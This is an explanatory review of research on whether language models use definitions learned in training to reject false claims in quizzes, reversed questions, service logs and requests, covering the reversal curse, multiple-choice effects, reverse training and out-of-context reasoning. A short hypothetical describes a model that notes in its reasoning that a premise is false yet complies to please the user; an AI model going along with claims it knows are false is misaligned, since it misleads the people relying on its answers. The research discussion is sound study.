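# Can Language Models Use Definitions They Have Learned to Reject Implausible Claims in Other Formats?

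## What it takes to use a definition against a false claim

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting it. Training on very large amounts of writing teaches the model many facts, including what words mean and what named things are. The model can usually define a common term correctly when asked, but it may still go along with a claim that the definition rules out if the claim appears in a service report or a request for help. People now give these models documents to check, summarise and act on, so it matters whether the models can use a fact learned in one form to reject an error or a lie that appears in another.

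### How a definition gets into a model

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by assigning a probability to every possible next word. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "so long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. The model answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the most likely next word is "Charles", and after that "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers.

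The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. A model that gets good at finishing a sentence about being surrounded by roses, dahlias and peonies has learned, in some form, that these are flowers. Stored knowledge is whatever a model can use because training put it into the weights, and definitional knowledge is the part of it that has the form "A is B". But pretraining only adjusts the model to predict how each text continues. Whether the model can then use the fact for any other purpose depends on chance and on the rest of the training data.

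Developers can change the weights again afterwards through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of developers training a general model further on radiological images. Instruction tuning, a common type of fine-tuning, uses questions and commands paired with suitable responses. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to teach a model an invented fact in exactly one form, and be confident that the model has never been trained on it in any other.

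How well a model uses a definition can also depend on whether the definition is in its context, the text it has in front of it when it answers. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes the context and the network's momentary activity but not the weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could name invented celebrities from their one-line descriptions. It scored close to perfect with all the training sentences in its context, but close to zero after fine-tuning on the same sentences, which always put the name first. The gap was smaller on other material, and fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on such reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. Still, at least for some uses, a sentence is clearly more useful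 to a model in its context than in its weights.

Chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, can bring facts the model has learned into the context. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model may answer "Camilo José Cela" at once, which is out-of-context reasoning because the intermediate steps appear nowhere in the text. Or it may first write that Swift was born in 1989 and then use that line to reach the answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that written reasoning helped even with simple one-step questions, producing correct answers that the model would otherwise almost never give. They also found that when the model made up a false fact in its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

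### One definition in five formats

Suppose a model has learned in training that a "dravel" (an invented word) is a pump with no moving parts. It later encounters the claim that a dravel's impeller needs oil. An impeller is the spinning part that pushes liquid through a pump, so a dravel cannot have one and the claim cannot be true. Here is the conflict in five formats.

| Format | What the model reads | An answer that uses the definition |
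|---|---|---|
| Quiz question | Which parts of a dravel need oil? | None, since it has no moving parts. |
| True-or-false item | True or false: a dravel's impeller needs oil. | False. |
| Reversed question | Which pump needs no oil because it has no moving parts? | A dravel. |
| Maintenance report | "Dravel 3 running hot. Impeller dry, oiled it, restarted." Summarise for the log. | A summary that points out that a dravel has no impeller. |
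| Request for repair steps | Write the steps for oiling the impeller on my dravel. | No steps, and an explanation that there is no impeller to oil. |

A model rejects a claim or premise when its answer calls it wrong and does not proceed as if it were right. An answer that gives six numbered steps for oiling the impeller, then notes that some dravels may lack one, does not count as a rejection. It is enough for the model to say that a machine with an impeller is not a dravel. The model does not need to know what really happened, since the technician may have oiled a different pump and written down the wrong name.

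Formats differ in word order, task, type of document, and the number of inferences between the definition and the conflict. Most rows of the table change more than one of these, so when an experiment compares two formats, a drop in performance may have more than one cause.

The simplest obstacle is word order. A definition goes from name to description, while a reversed question gives the description and asks for the name. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to produce A when given B, a failure called the reversal curse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder version in released models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reversed ones about facts it demonstrably had in its weights. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than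 direct ones for any of the 13 models.

That last result is really about the task. Recall is producing a fact from a cue, while recognition is judging or choosing when the candidate answer is already in view. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, for instance that something called Hoibalbali cures a certain disease. The training text contained only plain statements. The tests asked for the cure, asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and offered a false cure for the model to turn down. Recognition came before recall as training went on, and it survived later training on unrelated facts much better. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports something similar after fine-tuning on a single domain: the score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65.03 to 43.95, while scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady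 or rose slightly. (Those tests ask about different facts, so the comparison is a loose one.)

Having a false claim in view helps a model reject it less than one might expect. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to the same question, the models produced the new answer but kept confirming the old one. A model can therefore learn to accept a true claim without learning to reject a false one that contradicts it. For example, it could agree that dravels have no moving parts and, one question later, agree that their impellers need oil.

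The type of document matters because the surrounding text acts as a cue. Calderon and colleagues gave models the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing fact, then had them either complete it or answer a question placed at the end. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed this test for 95–98% of the facts. Without the passage, and without written reasoning, frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because models were credited with having a fact if they succeeded at either of two tasks, but with recalling it only if they answered four questions correctly, two of them reversed. Rewording by itself made no significant difference. A service log differs from an encyclopedia entry more than any of these questions do, and nothing in it prompts for a definition.

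Finally, the model may need to draw inferences. "A dravel has moving parts" directly contradicts the definition. "A dravel's impeller needs oil" contradicts it only when combined with a second fact, that impellers move. Recognizing the problem with an order for two litres of lubricant for the dravels requires a third fact, about what lubricant is for. The model has to retrieve each additional fact at the right moment, and in a service log no question prompts it to do so.

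### Recalling, noticing, saying

To reject the claim about the impeller, a model has to recall the definition of a dravel, detect that the claim conflicts with it, and state the conflict. These three requirements organize the evidence that follows, but a network need not meet them in separate steps or in that order.

Suppose three models all write instructions for oiling a dravel's impeller, though a dravel has no impeller. The first never properly learned the word and needs more or better training on the fact. The second can define a dravel but didn't use the definition in its answer, so it needs a prompt to check claims against definitions. The third wrote in its reasoning that a dravel has no impeller, then gave the steps because the user had asked for them. It needs training that stops rewarding agreement. Since all three give the same wrong answer, telling them apart takes a second observation.

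Recall can be tested with a direct question, asked in several ways. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reword a question the model got wrong and vary the instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If no version draws the right answer, the fact is probably absent or inaccessible. If any version does, the model had access to the fact but applied it inconsistently. About ten rewordings give fairly stable labels. However, a single right answer counts as access, and the typical question that passed was answered correctly on only 17% of rewordings for one model and 13% for another. "The model knows what a dravel is" can therefore mean that it recalls the definition unreliably, and a study that relies on one direct question may misclassify a failure of recall as a failure of noticing.

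When a model does not detect that a claim conflicts with a definition, it can give the correct definition on request, but its answer and reasoning never mention the conflict. Similarly, when people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most say two, although they know that it was Noah. They might notice the error but be too polite to mention it. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tried to rule this out by including "can't say" among the options and warning that some questions had no answer. Their 98 students still fell for about half of the distorted questions. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers helped only a little. They also describe an older experiment that compared instructions to overlook small errors with instructions to answer literally. If people noticed the swapped name and politely let it pass, overlooking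 errors should have been harder because it would require an extra step, but it was easier. Most of the failure therefore seems to come from not noticing the error.

It is much less clear whether the same holds for models. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked three models from 2024 about the positions of German political parties, first directly and then in questions that assumed a false position. Even where OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the false premise on all three attempts in only 52.69% of cases, so poor recall was not the whole problem. The answers alone don't show whether the model missed the conflict or avoided disagreeing. There is some reason to suspect avoidance, because GPT-4o answered direct questions correctly 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 63.6% when it was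 no.

If a conflict appears in a model's reasoning or internal activity but not in its answer, this suggests that the model noticed the conflict and failed to say so. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots with web search 100 multiple-choice news questions, each with one fact altered. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught the altered fact 78% of the time but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 caught it 59% of the time and answered 70% correctly, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute to good search results. These results show that a model can catch an altered fact and still answer incorrectly, or miss it and answer correctly. However, four models is a small sample, and the figures don't measure recall from the weights because the facts came from the web.

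Right answers can also mislead because a model that calls every claim false would score perfectly on a test made only of false claims. Davidson and colleagues guard against this by mixing true and false candidates and averaging the two scores, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. A dravel test would likewise need to include some reports about dravels with nothing wrong in them.

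### What different kinds of evidence can show

Fine-tuning on invented facts gives researchers the most control, because they know the format in which the model was trained on each fact. It is the best way to test whether a fact carries over to another format, though facts learned from a few hundred artificial sentences may not behave like knowledge from pretraining. Researchers can use theory and very small models to explain why facts carry over unevenly. Knowledge editing, which changes one fact in a trained model, tests whether the facts that depend on it also change.

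Tests of released models use real concepts that training has covered many times, but outsiders rarely know in what forms. The tests closest to ordinary use put false premises in questions, or falsehoods in documents or long conversations. These tests require the model to recall the relevant fact, notice the conflict and point it out, so testers also need to ask about the fact directly to establish that the model knew it.

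Researchers can train simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations to detect a conflict that does not appear in the model's answer. Detecting the conflict this way does not show how the rest of the network uses that signal. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected corrupted context almost perfectly but did not predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

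## Training on invented facts and reversing the question

Reversing a question is about the smallest format change a test can make, but it can cause a trained model to fail completely. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this by fine-tuning models on short statements about invented people and then asking about them in both directions. Later work has narrowed the finding. One experiment that used multiple choice instead of open questions suggests that the reversal curse matters less for rejecting false claims than it first appears, and that a different effect of word order matters more.

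### Thirty facts in each direction

GPT-4 invented the people in the facts, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed a virtual reality film, and Uriah Hawthorne, who composed a symphony called *Abyssal Melodies*. Thirty facts always put the name first, thirty always put the description first, and thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the order of name and description, which made 900 documents for each of the one-order groups.

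Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on all of this and tested it on new wordings. For the description-first facts, it gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the prompt contained the description. When the prompt contained the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. The name-first facts came out at 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. (The 50% is partly an artefact of strict scoring, since a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

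A model can learn something too weakly for it to show up in its answers, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind the answers for the name-first facts. They compared the probability the model gave the right name after a description with the probability it gave a random name from the same training set. Across four sizes of GPT-3, trained three times each, none of the 12 runs showed a statistically significant difference. In 11 of them, the right name's probability was slightly lower on average. After training on 30 wordings of the fact about Barrington and her film, the models were no more likely to connect the film with her than with anyone else on the list.

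None of the attempted fixes helped. After training on a larger data set of 40,000 documents, the smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. Llama, Meta's family of open models, did no better. But every size of GPT-3 could reverse nearly all the statements when the prompt contained them after three worked examples.

A further experiment used instructions in place of facts. Some instructions put the question before the answer. Others put the answer first, such as an instruction to answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see the question about your favourite childhood book. For 1,000 of the 1,100 question-answer pairs, the training data also included the finished exchange, to show how to follow such instructions. On the remaining 100, Llama models with 7 to 30 billion parameters gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time if the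 instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time if it had put the answer first. So the problem extends beyond biography. A rule such as "add a warning when a report mentions X" also uses the less effective order, with the response before the condition that should trigger it.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always give a valid inverse, a caution that applies particularly to definitions. Berglund and colleagues wrote each description to fit exactly one person, but ordinary definitions may not be so specific. If "a dravel is a pump with no moving parts", we can conclude that a pump with no moving parts is a dravel only when no other pump fits the description. A model that declines to reverse an ordinary definition may therefore be right.

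### Why only one direction improves

Call the name A and the description B. Next-word training on "A is B" raises p(B | A), the probability of B once A has appeared, and takes no account of p(A | B), the probability of A given B. In ordinary probability theory the two are tied together by Bayes' rule:

p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B)

If p(B | A) goes up and nothing changes for the other names, p(A | B) has to go up too. But a network computes the two probabilities separately, from different inputs, and next-word training does nothing to keep them consistent.

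Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, proposed this explanation and tested it by changing the training task. They used GLM, which can learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. The 2-billion-parameter version named the right person from a description 0% of the time after next-word training on the invented celebrities, and 88% of the time after blank-filling on the same sentences. For the 10-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0% and 74%.

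Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, narrowed the cause further. They trained models with blanks but never blanked out A, so that the models saw text on both sides and still never had to predict A from B. Success on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three data sets where they tried it. What counts, then, is whether training ever asks for A when B is given. (They also found signs that a model which succeeds in both directions stores them as two separate entries.)

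### Real celebrities and newer models

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people, with no fine-tuning. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. That gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity for 33% of the pairs. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked for her son.

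The two percentages have different bases, because the second test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction. For those pairs, the comparison is 100% against 33%. The 33% is also generous, because one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success.

Even so, the celebrity test is only indirect evidence for the reversal curse. Outsiders don't know what GPT-4 was trained on, so they can't check that these facts mostly appeared with the celebrity first. The parents are also far more obscure than their children, and a name that rarely appears in the training data may be a poor cue for anything, whatever the word order. GPT-4 may also have been trained to withhold information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues addressed this last possibility by testing the original Llama models, which had no such training, and found a similar gap, but that test doesn't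 rule out obscurity as a cause.

Grosse and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Berglund and colleagues, provide better evidence that pretraining has the same effect. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts contributed to a model's output, in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Texts with A before B contributed far more to the model producing B after A than texts with B before A did.

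Models of 2025 and 2026 do much better on reversed questions about well-documented facts. In the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, written reasoning cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two, by adding 19 points to the reversed score and 12 to the direct one. But 12 of the 13 models still did worse on reversed questions, and for 40–50% of the facts that the larger models failed on, they had trouble only with the reversed questions.

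This test was easier than the one about celebrities' parents. When a reversed question would have had several right answers, the question-writing program added details so that only one answer fit. For example, when it asked which film had premiered at a festival, it also named the director, which gave the model more information than one unfamiliar name. Facts from Wikipedia also often appear elsewhere on the web in other word orders.

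Fine-tuning evidence suggests that newer models still learn facts in one direction and have simply seen more facts stated both ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B, a Google model from 2025, ordinary next-word training on some facts stated in only one direction and many others stated in both. The model scored close to 0% on the reversals it had not seen. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report nearly the same result for a one-billion-parameter model. Both models are small, and a frontier model might do better. But if a rare term and its definition appear in training in only one order, a model will probably still have trouble recalling the first from the second.

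### The same facts as multiple choice

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, used the same invented celebrities with a different test. They fine-tuned eight open chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the name-first and description-first facts together. Then they asked about each fact in both directions, once as an open question and once with four options, where guessing would score 25%. The wrong options came from other facts in the same group, so all four were equally familiar.

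Here are the results for one of the smallest models and one of the largest. The open scores are the share of the correct answer's words that the response contained, and the multiple-choice scores are the percentage of correct choices.

| Training sentence | Question asks for | Mistral 7B, open | Mistral 7B, multiple choice | Llama 3 70B, open | Llama 3 70B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
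| Name is description | Description | 91.5 | 74.7 | 94.8 | 76.0 |
| Name is description | Name | 0.6 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 65.7 |
| Description is name | Description | 5.8 | 24.2 | 5.5 | 24.1 |
| Description is name | Name | 94.2 | 22.3 | 95.8 | 26.7 |

The second row shows that the reversal curse appears with an open-ended question but disappears with multiple choice. Mistral almost never produces the name when asked who directed the film, but it can use the fact when given four names to choose from, picking the right one about three-quarters of the time.

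The last row is much stranger, because recognizing an answer is usually easier than recalling it. After training on "description is name", Mistral answers the open question almost perfectly but does no better than chance when asked to choose the correct name from four. The six smaller models all behaved this way, scoring 84.6–94.2% on the open question and 22.3–31.4% on multiple choice. When Lin and colleagues asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, it correctly answered Uriah Hawthorne, but it chose Leona Hargrove when they offered it Hawthorne and three other names.

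Lin and colleagues explain both results by supposing that when a question contains both names and descriptions, the model uses the names to recall what it knows. If it learned the facts name first, each name in the options lets it recall that person's description and compare it with the one in the question. If it learned the facts description first, the names don't help it recall anything useful, even though it could recall the answer from the description, as the open test shows.

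Bayes' rule shows why the first route works. If four names are equally likely beforehand, the name that makes the description most probable is also the most probable name given the description. The model can therefore choose by comparing p(B | A), the probability of the description given each name, and doesn't need p(A | B). This comparison requires a list of options, which an open question doesn't provide.

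To test their account, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models wrote a sentence with a name as its subject in 70–100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. With real celebrities and no fine-tuning, the range was 91–100%. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed *Abyssal Melodies* and then chose Pendleton. In the middle and later layers of the network, names also scored well above descriptions on a measure of how much each word influenced the answer.

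Writing the fact down had mixed effects. For description-first facts, three of the four models' scores on choosing a name rose to 42–48%, still far below their open scores. For name-first facts, all four models' scores on the same task fell, from 65–72% to 33–60%. Perhaps starting a sentence with a name commits the model to one option before it has compared them all.

Several simpler explanations don't fit the results. The names and descriptions appear together equally often in both groups, so the models can't just be matching words that co-occur. The pattern was the same when the invented names had more tokens than the descriptions, and when book titles were paired with plots. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed at chance even after 20 passes over the training data, compared with three in the main experiment. Practice questions about other invented people improved scores only for those people.

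The habit may come from ordinary writing. Lin and colleagues sampled English Wikipedia sentences that contain a person's name and found that the name was the subject in 76.9% of them. They believe this causes the bias but could not show it without training a model from scratch. They also tested no closed models. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed multiple-choice questions are no harder for recent models. This fits the name-first half of the table, since a Wikipedia article usually names its subject before describing it, but it does not test the description-first half.

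### From recall direction to rejection

None of these experiments asked a model to check a claim, so what follows is inference. A reversed question gives one of the two terms and asks for the other, while a false claim such as "Leona Hargrove composed *Abyssal Melodies*" gives both the person and the symphony. The model therefore doesn't have to produce A from B. It needs one of the terms to trigger recall of the fact, so success may depend on whether that term is the one the fact was learned from.

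Suppose a model has learned the word "dravel" only from sentences such as "A dravel is a pump with no moving parts", so training has raised p(no moving parts | dravel). The model then reads a report about oiling a dravel's impeller. If Lin and colleagues are right, recall will start from the word "dravel" in the report. The model can then recall the definition in the direction it was trained on, so the reversal curse is not an obstacle.

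Now suppose the model has learned the word only from sentences such as "A pump with no moving parts is called a dravel". Training has raised p(dravel | pump with no moving parts), so the model can supply the word when given the description and appears to have learned the definition. But the report supplies the word "dravel", and to reject its claim the model needs p(no moving parts | dravel), which training left unchanged. This is harder than the multiple-choice test, because the test included the description and the report mentions only an impeller.

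A test of whether a model could catch a misuse of "dravel" should give it the word and ask for the definition. A vocabulary quiz that gives the definition and asks for the word tests recall in the wrong direction.

The reversal curse becomes a problem when a claim describes a thing correctly but gives it the wrong name. For example, a log entry might read "new pump, no moving parts, entered as a sprell". If the model has learned that a sprell is a piston pump, it can recall that definition from the name and detect the conflict. If it has never seen the word "sprell", it can object only by working out from the description that the pump is a dravel, which name-first training does not enable it to do.

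There are reasons to be cautious about this argument. Multiple choice always includes the right answer, so the model only has to rank the options, whereas to reject a false claim it has to recognise the error without seeing a correct alternative. Davidson and colleagues' models kept confirming an old answer after learning a new one, which shows how different those tasks can be. Even in the favourable direction, Mistral scored 91.5 on the open question and only 74.7% on multiple choice, so the right cue does not guarantee a correct answer. Lin and colleagues worked with people and books, and a common noun such as "pump" or "dravel" may not prompt recall as strongly as a proper name does.

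Researchers could test this argument with a small experiment. They could teach one model a set of definitions with the term first and another model the same definitions with the term last, then give both a mix of reports that use the terms correctly and reports that misuse them. If the argument is right, the first model should catch more of the errors, even if the second is better at supplying the terms.

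### Training on text in reverse

If a model learns only the direction it has to predict, training it to predict both may help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The backwards copy of "a dravel is a pump with no moving parts" begins with "parts" and ends with "dravel a", so the model has to predict the term after seeing its description.

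But reversing text word by word scrambles names. A model that has only seen "Barrington Daphne" in a backwards sentence can't easily produce "Daphne Barrington" in a normal one, so Golovneva and colleagues tried two variants. One uses a separate program to find names and keeps the words within each name in order. The other cuts the text into chunks of random length, up to 25 tokens in the main experiments, and reverses the order of the chunks but not the words inside them.

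For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on the invented celebrities, reversing the text in random chunks raised success at producing the name for name-first facts from 0% to 99%. For description-first facts, where the model has to produce the description from the name, success rose from 4% to 70%. Preserving only the names raised it to just 6%, because the words in the long descriptions were still reversed. Performance in the trained direction hardly changed.

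In a test on 100,000 invented biographies, models trained with either variant supplied a person's full name 98–100% of the time when given all six details, but about 0% of the time when given only the birth date. The name comes after all the details in a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from the whole set. This is a drawback for catching errors in documents, since a service log may well mention only one detail.

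Reverse training also doubles the number of tokens to process, so with a fixed amount of computing power the model sees half as much text. Golovneva and colleagues compared 1.4-billion-parameter models, one trained normally on two trillion tokens and others trained on one trillion tokens in both directions. Across nine standard benchmarks, the normal model averaged 49.4% and the model trained with random-chunk reversal averaged 48.8%. A normal model trained on the same one trillion tokens averaged 47.5%, so reverse training helps when text is scarcer than computing power. Because finding names takes a lot of computation, they did it for only 5% of the pretraining data and reversed the rest word by word.

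The gains on real facts were small. The model with 5% name-preserving data could name a celebrity from the parent's name within ten tries 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the normal model trained on twice as much text. Both also did poorly on the forward question, so these models were probably too small to know many of the facts. Reversing the fine-tuning data was essential for new facts. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models named the person in a name-first fact 0% of the time.

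Ma and colleagues later changed the training data in a different way, using a recipe called the Identity Bridge, and their one-billion-parameter model scored about 50% on reversed questions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) changed the model's design and report that the new design overcomes the curse without special data.

These remedies are meant to help models produce the missing half of a fact, which may not be enough to help them recognise it. Lin and colleagues tried blank-filling on their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For name-first facts, its score on naming the person rose from 0.3 to 92.1. For description-first facts, multiple choice stayed at chance. Their account suggests this was because the model could rarely recall a description from a name in the options, since it still scored only 5.3 when asked to do so directly. Random-chunk reversal reaches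 70% on recalling descriptions from names, which makes it the more promising remedy for rejecting claims. But Golovneva and colleagues tested only whether models could complete the facts, not whether they could pick out a true one or reject a false one.

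## Training on invented facts and testing what models infer from them

Answering a reversed question only requires a model to recall the other half of a fact. To catch a false claim about a dravel, the model has to apply the definition without being asked for it, usually together with something else it has learned. Researchers have tested this by fine-tuning models on invented facts and checking for answers or behaviour that follow from those facts but don't appear in the training text. Models make some of these inferences but fail at others that seem no harder. Very few of the tests involve a false claim.

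### Definitions of out-of-context reasoning

Evans defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the context. The reasoning can happen inside the network as it computes its answer, or during training, as the network finds a compact way to store many related examples. The premises can be in the context, so the definition includes a model immediately giving the value of 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) when the prompt contains the whole expression.

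Evans notes that other definitions exist. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) requires the facts to come from training and to have no direct connection to the prompt. This version is closer to the dravel problem, where the definition is in the weights and only the claim is in the context. In most of the tests below, the model also can't write out its reasoning, which makes them harder than ordinary use.

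Evans concedes that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or simply remembered the answer. Invented facts largely remove this doubt.

### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark answers with a country's international calling code. The training text contained no examples of either chatbot's answers. The test prompt gave Pangolin a question in English without mentioning German, and the model passed if it replied in German.

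GPT-3 scored at most 6% across the seven tasks after training on 300 identical copies of each description. It scored 2% before training, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. After training on 300 different paraphrases of each description, it scored 17%. Examples of other chatbots performing other tasks did not help unless the training set also included paraphrases. The need for paraphrases could matter for technical terms, because manuals and catalogues often copy a definition word for word. A model might be trained on many copies of such a definition and still be unable to act on it.

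Recalling a chatbot's description was much easier for the models than acting on it. Given enough data, even the smallest models learned to answer newly worded questions about what a chatbot does, but they improved less at doing it themselves. Some of that gap is a lack of skill, since small models were also worse at the tasks when the prompt included the description.

In a harder version, the prompt identified the chatbot only by the company that made it, and a separate training document gave the name of that company's chatbot. The best model averaged 9%, although with one prompt GPT-3 correctly answered in German most of the time.

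### Identifying something from its behaviour

A service log may describe how a pump behaves without naming it correctly. A model reading the log then has to infer the name from the behaviour, which is a form of abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this with three chatbots in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot. They then showed the model a conversation in which the assistant had behaved like one of the three chatbots, and asked for its name and a description of its behaviour.

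After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, but it already did so 49% of the time with no examples. It failed to name Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers, or Axolotl, which uses words that start with vowels. Seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give that name. GPT-4o mini showed no ability to infer any of the three names from the replies.

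Imran and colleagues suggest that the other two names may be harder to produce because they contain more tokens, but GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour than that of the other two. A reply in German may be easier to recognise than a reply full of vowels. With one success in three, it is hard to say how often a model could identify a thing from its features.

A description can also affect a model's later training. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in rounds on replies with more and more words that start with vowels. A copy that had already learned Axolotl's description reached 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while a copy that had not learned it took seven. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a small model for writing positive film reviews, and gave a much larger reward, which the prompt didn't mention, for writing in German. The model learned to get the larger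 reward only if its earlier training had included Pangolin's description. So a fact that rarely shows up in a model's answers may still have affected its weights.

### Definitions from reliable and unreliable sources

Real training text contains both true and false definitions, so it matters which ones a model adopts. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by giving famous people meaningless aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, which was a random six-character string, followed by an alias and a name, such as "xyz" and "Cleopatra". There were two tags, each representing a different source.

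In the first stage, they fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions mixed with questions and answers about the aliases. When a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person it named, so the answer to a question about what "xyz" did was "queen". When a definition had the unreliable tag, the answers didn't fit. For example, if a definition with this tag said "abc" was Socrates, the answers might place "abc" in the United Kingdom.

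The second stage contained only definitions, all for new aliases, some with one tag and some with the other. Every definition matched the answers the test counted as correct, so the two groups differed only in their tag. When the model then answered questions about the new aliases, it did slightly better on those with the reliable tag, a small but statistically clear difference. The difference was relatively larger when the questions asked directly for the name behind an alias, although overall scores on those questions were lower.

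In another version of the experiment, each tag correctly indicated whether a definition was reliable 95% of the time. The model relied more on false definitions with the usually reliable tag than on true definitions with the usually unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions. If pretraining works the same way, a model may learn an error from a usually reliable source despite having seen evidence against it.

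Some of the results don't fit the explanation that the model learned which tags to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also included a third tag, which the model first saw in the second stage. On the direct questions about names, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and the ranking of the tags changed when they combined the two stages into one.

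The model also doesn't appear to look up the source when it answers. A probe trained on its internal activations could not identify which tag had introduced an alias, except when the training definitions put the alias before the tag. The difference in how the model uses the definitions may instead arise during learning. Before the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the weight changes that would make a new definition more probable with those that would make the matching answers more probable. These changes were more alike for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning such a definition should also improve the answers more. On this account, the model uses unreliable definitions less because it learned them less well, and it has not stored the information that they are doubtful, which it would need in order to object to them.

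Word order mattered here too. The effect appeared only when the person's name came after the alias in the definition, and the model did very poorly when the name came first, as the reversal curse would predict.

In a small side experiment closer to rejection, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and trained only on definitions. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias after "is" than after "is not", but it was no better on questions about the person's attributes, such as the country they lived in. A model may therefore learn to associate two things even from a sentence that denies the link, so training it on "a dravel is not a piston pump" may not stop it from treating dravels as piston pumps.

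Berglund and colleagues found a similar preference for reliable sources. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 chatbots from two fictional news outlets that disagreed. For 40 of the chatbots, they also included a plain description that agreed with one of the outlets. When the more reliable outlet was right at least 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave that outlet's version for 92–100% of the other 20 chatbots. This test only required GPT-3 to recall the description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable outlet's version were inconclusive.

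### Inferring a rule that no document states

Models can also learn what a term means from examples of its use. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. One training example might show only that f(19) gives 6, and another the result for a different number. None of the examples defined f, but when asked for a definition, the model could answer "x // 3", which is Python code for dividing x by three and rounding down.

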